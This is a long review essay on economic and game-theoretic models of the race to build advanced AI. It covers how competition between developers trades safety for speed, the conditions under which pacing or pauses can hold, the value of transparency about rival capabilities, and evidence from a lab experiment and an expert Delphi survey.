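In the older model, precautions slow a team down but use up no money, staff or chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI.

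One paper finds that if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

The expected value of achieving AGI also turns negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet the firms continue to race. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, and doom is a loss of 200 for every firm. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, success is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. If crowding pushes the chance up to 40 percent, success is worth 60 − 80 = −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm whose rival builds it first faces the same chance of doom without the prize, for an average loss of 80, so it is still better off winning.

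But no firm can choose that outcome alone. If one of ten equal firms quits, the other nine carry on, and the firm that quit still faces an expected loss of 80 from doom. If it stays, it faces the same loss but has a one-in-ten chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is 6 − 80 = −74, which is still better than −80. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda says that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The example assumes that the risk stays the same when one firm leaves, which is roughly right for ten firms but clearly wrong for two.

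UChicago Harris suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn loudly about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone would free each firm from having to keep up with the rest, so a firm might want one for purely selfish reasons. The model shows that warning about AI and building it are consistent, but it can't show that competitive pressure is why these executives do both. They might also believe, as Coxon reported of Anthropic's staff, that they would handle the technology better than their rivals.

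More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical number. Extra chips or money can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than that, because a firm then has room to work on safety alongside capability, but they make it more dangerous when there are more. A government that restricted chips without knowing which case applied could therefore increase the risk. To find out, it would have to know how much firms value the prize and how much a given amount of safety spending reduces the danger, and nobody has good figures for either.

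Here too, firms decide once and for all, so they cannot respond to each other. This matters because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a high hazard rules out perpetual racing if firms can respond.

### Whether a crowd is worse than a pair

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about numbers a year before that paper, which Polborn co-wrote. In its model, each developer chooses how few restrictions to put on its AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI a stronger competitor but raise the risk of crossing a threshold, unknown in advance, that triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Only the least restricted system determines that risk, since it would cross the threshold first.

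In this model, two competitors are more reckless than one. If the prize is small compared with the damage, they are also more reckless than three or ten. A developer's gain from being slightly stronger than its N − 1 equal rivals is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. With many developers, a small advantage rarely changes who wins. The harm doesn't shrink in the same way, because the developer that loosens its restrictions the most raises the danger for everyone, including itself.

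The two models differ in what they assume a new competitor brings. In the 2026 model, a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, and a larger share of it goes to speed. In Polborn's earlier model, a newcomer brings its own technology, takes nothing away from the others, and creates no extra danger unless it goes further than they do. Neither model fits every case. A start-up founded by people who leave OpenAI and rent chips that OpenAI wanted is closer to the 2026 model. A Chinese state project with its own engineers and chips is closer to the earlier one, except that it would also add one more place where something could go wrong.

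In Polborn's model, all developers end up equally reckless, however differently they weigh victory against catastrophe. The most reckless developer sets the level of danger, so a developer that holds back only weakens its own position. For the same reason, it is always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions. Better equilibria may also exist, but how good they can be depends only on the developer that values winning most. If a slight edge is nearly certain to decide the contest, these better equilibria disappear, even if every developer cares far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

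Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay releasing an AI system to learn from what happens to their rivals. Waiting helps only if a rival's accident is small enough to learn from. The paper also shows that firms may race to the bottom, which is more likely when their technologies are similar.

### What one more month is worth

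*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competitors go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If there is none, each developer keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

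In this model, delay lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but people also live with each dangerous system for longer. Gan combines the two effects in V, "the value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H. H is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If V is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers H by 0.01.

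Suppose one of N equal developers could arrive a month earlier by doing more research. Each developer's systems account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its hurry adds V/N to the hazard that everybody faces. This reduces the expected earnings of all N developers by a fraction V/N, for a total loss of V, measured in units of one developer's stake. The developer that hurries takes only its own V/N into account. The remaining (N − 1)·V/N, which falls on its competitors, is the hazard externality.

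Hurrying also brings two gains. Money that comes a month earlier is worth more, by the monthly discount rate r. The developer is also more likely to win the prize, by an amount that depends on κ, the sensitivity of the contest to time. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^κ, which adds κ(N − 1)/N² to its chance of winning if all N developers start level. If the prize is a share π of everything the developers together stand to gain, it is worth Nπ times what a single developer expects to get. The improved chance of winning is therefore worth κ(N − 1)π/N times that expected gain.

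A developer has no reason to change its pace when the cost it counts equals what it gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least the amount on the right-hand side. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the whole of V counts. The required reduction is then just r. Racing raises it by (N − 1)·r because of the hazard externality and by κ(N − 1)π because of the contest.

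Gan's main case has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and a prize worth half of the total value. The hurdle is then 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, 33 times the 0.25 percent at which a common rule would stop slowing the developers down.

If all three racing developers took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent, but none of them will take that month unless the others have to. Under a rule that applied to all three, they would keep slowing down until another month lowered the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

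### The calibrated race

These are the main results for different numbers of developers and different rules:

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
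| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a pause, with developers spending only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research. They still finish within six years because, in the model, compute doubles every six months, so they end with nearly 3,000 times as much as they had at the start. If politics allowed only a year of delay, most of the benefit would be lost.

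The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two developers to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, because each developer takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more competitors to take the prize from. Gan assumes here that newcomers bring their own compute and that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each additional developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the calibrated cases, which go up to five developers.

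Restraint by a single developer reduces risk much less than the same restraint by all three. If one developer drops to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder pledges do about as badly by this measure. If one developer limits itself to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

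The rivals slow down because their own chances of winning the prize rise from a third to nearly a half, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less left to win. But Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the business each developer keeps anyway, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times as large, and with four, more than 8 times. Below these values, rivals speed up. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, competitors should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down. The two models agree when there are two developers, but with more, whether rivals slow down in Gan's model depends on the size of the prize.

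When safety research advances, developers use part of the gain to move faster. If a month of safety work taught researchers 25 percent more than Gan assumes, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace. But developers respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For the same reason, safety audits like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, do not slow the race in the model, but immediate publication of every finding would.

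### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan's inputs are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the speed of the race, setting the research share at 50 percent and then choosing κ so that three competing developers would pick that share. The contest's 7.5 in the sum is therefore what remains after subtracting the 0.75 for impatience and the hazard externality from V, which is 8.3 percent at that speed. The model shows how strongly the contest must reward speed if developers race that fast while knowing the danger, but it can't predict how fast they will race.

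Whether the contest causes most of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. Racing carries a 75 percent risk, 69 percentage points more than the common rule. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each developer first counts all of the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

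The two causes multiply each other, so neither order is the correct one. A developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from the contest. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share averages 65 percent over both orders. If the chance is 25 percent instead, the contest's share is 69 percent when it goes first and 20 percent when it goes second. The average is then 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. A reader who finds 75 percent far too high therefore has more reason to worry about who bears the danger than about the prize.

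Delay is valuable only if safety research makes later systems less dangerous, whether or not developers are competing. The calibration assumes that a year of research at the ordinary pace removes almost two-thirds of the hazard from all later systems. If the research made no progress, every extra month would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Anyone who doubts that alignment research will make progress in the next few years therefore has reason to doubt the 6 percent too.

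Gan also leaves out everyone except the developers. The common rule in the model maximises what they earn, so the hazard externality covers only the losses they impose on each other. It excludes the deaths of people who own no shares in an AI company, and the model also leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner.

### Why coming first has to pay

In all three models, a developer keeps the reward for speed but shares the danger with others. Developers can therefore choose speed over safety without being reckless or misjudging the odds. A developer without rivals would be more careful than two competing ones, at least about accidents, which complicates efforts to prevent concentration of power.

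The assumption that coming first is much better than coming second drives the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut its safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that speed is valuable because it makes a firm more likely to be first. Without a reward for speed, the developers in Gan's model would use 0.33 percent of their compute for capability research. But the advantage of coming first needn't be overwhelming to sustain the 18-month race. With the fitted value of κ, which measures how sensitive the contest is to time, a developer that arrives a full year before two rivals that arrive together has only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three tie. If the contest were half as sensitive to time, the research share would fall to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent.

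A real lead may not be worth even this much, since rivals may catch up within months. But developers who believe that the first to automate research will win everything will race whether or not it's true. Evidence that leads don't last could therefore slow them down without any change in the law.

The models also suggest that the effect of distribution on the race depends on what is distributed. Giving more developers enough compute to train frontier systems adds competitors, which makes the race more dangerous in most of these models. Access to another developer's AI system doesn't add a competitor at the frontier. Sharing the income from AI would make the race less dangerous if developers agreed to it beforehand, because winning would be worth less. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the total value to a quarter and leaves the contest otherwise unchanged, the three developers use 8 percent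 of their compute for capability research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

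## When restraint is in a competitor's own interest

People who say nobody can risk slowing down usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank RAND, uses that game as the starting point for analysing competition between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the description, which it treats as a central tenet of the case for racing. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma will hold back only when somebody makes them. If the race is not one, some developers may be racing against their own interests and would stop if they could count on the others to stop too.

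### One game, three answers

Conitzer tests the description by varying the damage in his two-developer game. A developer still gains 1 by starting self-improvement, but each start now does expected damage of r, instead of 0.75, to both developers. If the risks add up, two starts do damage of 2r to each. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
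| A holds back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes A's own payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, so A should start if r is below 1 and hold back if r is above 1. The two of them may end up better or worse off than if neither had started.

| Damage r | Both start | Start alone | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
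| 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

With r = 1/4, both developers start, and both are better off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a Deadlock. It is easily mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma because starting is the dominant choice in both. The rounds in the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are also Deadlocks, and only the accumulated risk of disaster turns the whole game into a dilemma. With r = 3/4, both start and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With r = 3/2, starting is a mistake because it hurts the developer that does it more than it helps. The prisoner's dilemma needs r to lie between 1/2 and 1, so someone who thinks self-improvement would probably be a catastrophe and also calls the race a prisoner's dilemma is likely to be contradicting themselves, at least if the risks are additive.

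They may not add up. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt is then no more dangerous than the first, and the damage is r whether one developer starts or both do:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

This game is never a prisoner's dilemma. If r is below 1, starting is the dominant choice, but both developers gain from it. If r is above 1, neither choice is dominant, and the game has the same two equilibria as Conitzer's flammable house: both developers start, or neither does.

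Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up with the bad outcome, since not lighting candles looks like the natural default. His best explanation is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles that never started a fire, and when the shops suddenly sold only huge ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting candles. AI developers have likewise got used to everybody pushing ahead with weaker systems.

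He suspects the truth is between the two versions. If a second start does half as much damage as the first, then by the same comparisons the game is a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, a flammable house for r between 1 and 2, and a game in which nobody should start for r above 2.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how much a rival's success harms a developer. Conitzer sets this harm to zero and says that another value wouldn't affect his argument, which is true of each developer's best choice. But suppose a rival's start lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, through lost business or security, even if nothing goes wrong. At r = 3/4, with risks that don't add up, starting is still dominant, but both developers now end up at −0.25, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. People who use the term for the AI race often have something like this in mind, because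 they compare it to a nuclear arms race. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version in which a country loses 1 by building bombs and takes 2 from the other country if it alone builds them. The main damage there falls on the enemy, whereas an AI system that escapes control would also harm its developer. Once that harm exceeds the benefit, a developer has no reason to start if its rival holds back, however much starting would hurt the rival.

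### Unequal rivals

Real competitors differ in strength, and this can produce a situation that is neither a dilemma nor a flammable house. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which removes the risk but also costs capability. The preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Depending on the gap between the states and on how bad they think losing control would be, one of four things happens:

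- Both pause, because they see catastrophe as so costly that racing offers nothing worth having.
- Both race, because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This happens most easily when the two are nearly level.
- Each would pause if the other did, so the outcome depends on trust.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races, because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The last case matters to anyone who hopes the leading developer can calm the race by setting an example. The leader has every reason to stop, but stopping gives the other side an opening. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find something similar in their draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can either use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can wait. The danger comes from a capable laggard with a bitter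 enemy, because it can win only by cutting corners. In that situation, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up, whereas Roussel and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues before them, find that near-equality is dangerous. The difference probably comes from the option to wait, which lets equal rivals learn before they take a risk.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence is an example of the third case, the flammable house. They call it a trust dilemma. The usual argument for an American sprint assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under the same assumptions, the sprint itself threatens survival because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

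### Keeping pace with safety

So far each side has chosen only once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two years gains two units. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

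There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by a smaller amount, β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they face the hazard. If both advance exactly as fast as safety does, they avoid the hazard, but their profits grow at only g(α − β) a year.

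Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and that firms discount future profits at a rate δ. For every dollar of annual profit now, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1/(δ − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(δ + λ − (α − β))

The hazard, λ, works like extra discounting, because a firm collects future profits only if it still exists. Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that firms give up by not racing. With g = 0.5 and joint growth of 6 percent a year, they give up 3 percentage points, so pacing is better for both firms once the hazard exceeds 3 percent a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 14.3 times current profits. Racing is worth 20 times current profits if the hazard is 1 percent a year and 11.1 times if it is 5 percent.

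A steady 3 percent a year means a 26 percent chance of disaster within a decade, so firms would accept a lot of danger before they preferred to slow down. The 6 percent growth rate is only an example, and faster growth raises the threshold. If joint progress made profits grow by 40 percent a year, pacing would be worth more only when the hazard exceeded 20 percent a year. These firms care only about profit, though, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms gave any weight to other people's losses.

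This comparison shows which path both firms would prefer, which is not the same as the path they would take. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, they replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Taking α as 10 percent and β as 4 percent in the example, the results are:

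| Effective hazard | In the example | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 3% a year | Racing, and never permanent joint pacing from the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | 3% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from the comparison just made. The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm that slows down alone. A firm with a small lead sets the frontier, so it can make both firms safer for a while by slowing down. But it gives up its own growth at the full rate α, and its rival's advance hurts it whether or not it slows down. Against a rival that always races, the leader gains from slowing down only if the hazard is large enough to outweigh all of α.

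Between the cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader can slow to the pace of safety while its rival catches up. If the rival slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival will race regardless, the leader's brief restraint is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The leader therefore races, although the difference is less than 2 percent.

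Firms can also hold each other to pacing by threatening to race. Both keep to the pace of safety as long as neither departs from it, and after any departure both race forever. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every stage. The threat is credible because racing would then be each firm's best reply to the other's racing. But relying on it is dangerous, because a false alarm, a possibility the model leaves out, would set off the race the threat was meant to prevent.

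Faster safety research helps in this model, because firms that match their pace to it sacrifice less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers used part of any such improvement to go faster. But once the frontier is far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so even a leader that follows the pacing strategy keeps racing.

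### What rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a lag L between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn money, cause danger or become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can therefore race for a period L before anyone responds, and by then it has a lead of L(1 − g) that its rival can never close, even by racing. A longer lag makes this more tempting.

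Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag when the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag stays under a maximum. With the example's numbers and a 10 percent discount rate, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about nine months at a hazard of 3.1 percent a year and four years at 3.5 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is barely worthwhile.

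The longest tolerable lags are long only because the yearly rates in the example are low. If all the rates were ten times as high, those lags would be a tenth as long, or under a month and about five months. So if self-improvement sped up the whole industry, cheating would have to be detected sooner for restraint to hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. A shorter lag makes cheating less attractive, but racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

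Seeing a rival stop helps only if a firm sees it soon enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only once and for good, and that add no further risk after stopping. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a firm left alone in the race would want to stop. A firm can stop there because it knows the other will see this and follow. If firms are slow to find out, the one still racing may cause a disaster before it learns that its rival has stopped, so stopping first achieves little. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

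A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again.

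Fudenberg and Koh begin that paper with a public exchange at Davos in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh read this as a sign that the firms are in the flammable house case, where each would slow down if its rivals did.

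The answers don't settle whether Google is in a prisoner's dilemma or a flammable house. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everybody, since both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. One would have to ask whether Google would stay paused if all its rivals had stopped and only its own judgement kept it from resuming. It would resume in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a flammable house.

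### Knowing how strong a rival is

Knowing how strong a rival is raises a different problem from knowing whether it has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows how much this finding depends on the assumption that the best performer always wins.

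They keep most of the older model, with two states that each trade safety for performance, but they add luck. If the states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the slightest edge guarantees victory, and the older model reappears as a special case.

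States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn that they are close. If a slight edge decides the outcome, those cuts can be disastrous. As luck matters more, cutting corners helps a close competitor less, so it quickly restores its precautions. States that can't see each other's strength restore theirs more slowly, because a weak state never learns whether its position is hopeless and keeps taking risks.

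In the main example, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. Below that level, openness is safer. A race at m = 6 is very decisive, because a state whose performance is ahead by 0.48, the average capability gap between two states drawn at random, wins 95 percent of the time. States that don't even know their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own, as in the older model.

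Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also allows the loser of the race to cause harm, which the 2016 model excluded. The race becomes more dangerous the more overall safety depends on the loser, whatever the states know about each other, because each state relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own.

Historical cases show how secrecy can hurt. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. But the US Air Force believed it was behind, and the United States built missiles faster. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. A real and visible Soviet lead might have discouraged them, as the visible gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states has helped discourage most countries from building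 nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between competitors, so the examples illustrate the model but hardly test it. Hurrying a satellite launch also endangers far fewer people than hurrying a weapon.

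Whether openness about capabilities would calm the AI race therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That seems to describe a developer training a larger version of a known model much better than one looking for a new idea.

### How much trust restraint requires

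Developers don't know r, so they act on what they believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about states, and argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence doesn't show what the people who would order a pause believe. Researchers are divided. In surveys of more than 2,700 of them, cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

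Conitzer's second table shows that the more dangerous a developer believes starting to be, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. Take a developer that believes r, the ratio of damage to benefit, is above 1 and that a second start adds no damage. If it starts, it gets 1 − r, whatever its rival does. If it holds back, it gets −r when the rival starts and 0 when the rival doesn't. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least 1/r. A developer must be 67 percent sure that its rival will hold back if it puts the damage at 1.5 times the benefit, but only 10 percent sure if it puts the damage at ten times the benefit.

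Disagreement about the danger undermines this restraint. Suppose one developer believes r is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist will start whatever the other does. The pessimist knows this and expects a payoff of −0.5 if it starts and −1.5 if it holds back, so it starts too, even though it expects to regret it. If the two developers' risks added up, the pessimist would hold back but still suffer the damage the optimist caused. More evidence of danger helps only if it convinces the optimist and the pessimist knows that it has. Both can then hold back.

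## What experiments and developers' conduct show about competitive pressure

Theoretical models can show how a developer would act if it had certain goals and knew certain facts, but not whether people actually cut back on safety when a rival is close. The evidence on that comes from a laboratory game, surveys of experts, and what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### A race between paid volunteers

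In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 people play a game in pairs. They recruited the players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player took the role of a company competing with the other player's company to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. They could see the other's choice from the previous round and how far each had progressed.

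A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for a Safe choice, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

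Choosing Unsafe could lead to a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a player in a nine-round race could expect the following number of points:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | One Unsafe round against a rival who always plays Safe | Both always play Unsafe |
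|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A player can beat a rival who never takes a risk by choosing Unsafe in just one round, which is fairly safe even in the 90 percent group. If both players choose Unsafe every round, they tie. They then do far worse than if both had been careful in the two riskier groups, but slightly better in the 10 percent group.

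Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10 percent group later.

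They then searched the data for other patterns and found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. For a player who had just played Safe and was level in the race, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

The effect of lagging is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, so players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely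 to choose Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute laggards' risk-taking to fear of falling behind, but the rules allow an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could collect the higher payoff in every remaining round at no risk. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model took more risks for much the same reason.

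The experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless, because it had no comparison group of players who developed the technology without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the link between one player's move and the other's reply may not be causal.

These players were in a very different position from an AI company. They were ordinary members of an online panel, 44 percent of them South African, playing for small sums. Their accidents hurt only themselves, whereas part of the damage from a developer's accident would fall on others, so the developer has less reason to be careful. On the other hand, a company has lawyers and safety staff, answers to regulators, and can talk to its rivals. The finding that people copy a rival's last move is the most likely to apply to companies, because players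 in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments do the same.

Companies can copy only what they can see their rivals doing. Asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic was developing AI safely, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He blamed the "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Companies that lack this knowledge respond to what they imagine their rivals are doing, and the rivals' actual conduct could be better or worse.

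### What experts expect of the race

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could change their answers after reading one another's reasons. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race develop AI so fast that they become more likely to release unsafe systems.

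The experts rated the severity of competition at 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Centralisation of power was just below, at 3.47. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments went on as before, and a 7 percent chance if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures.

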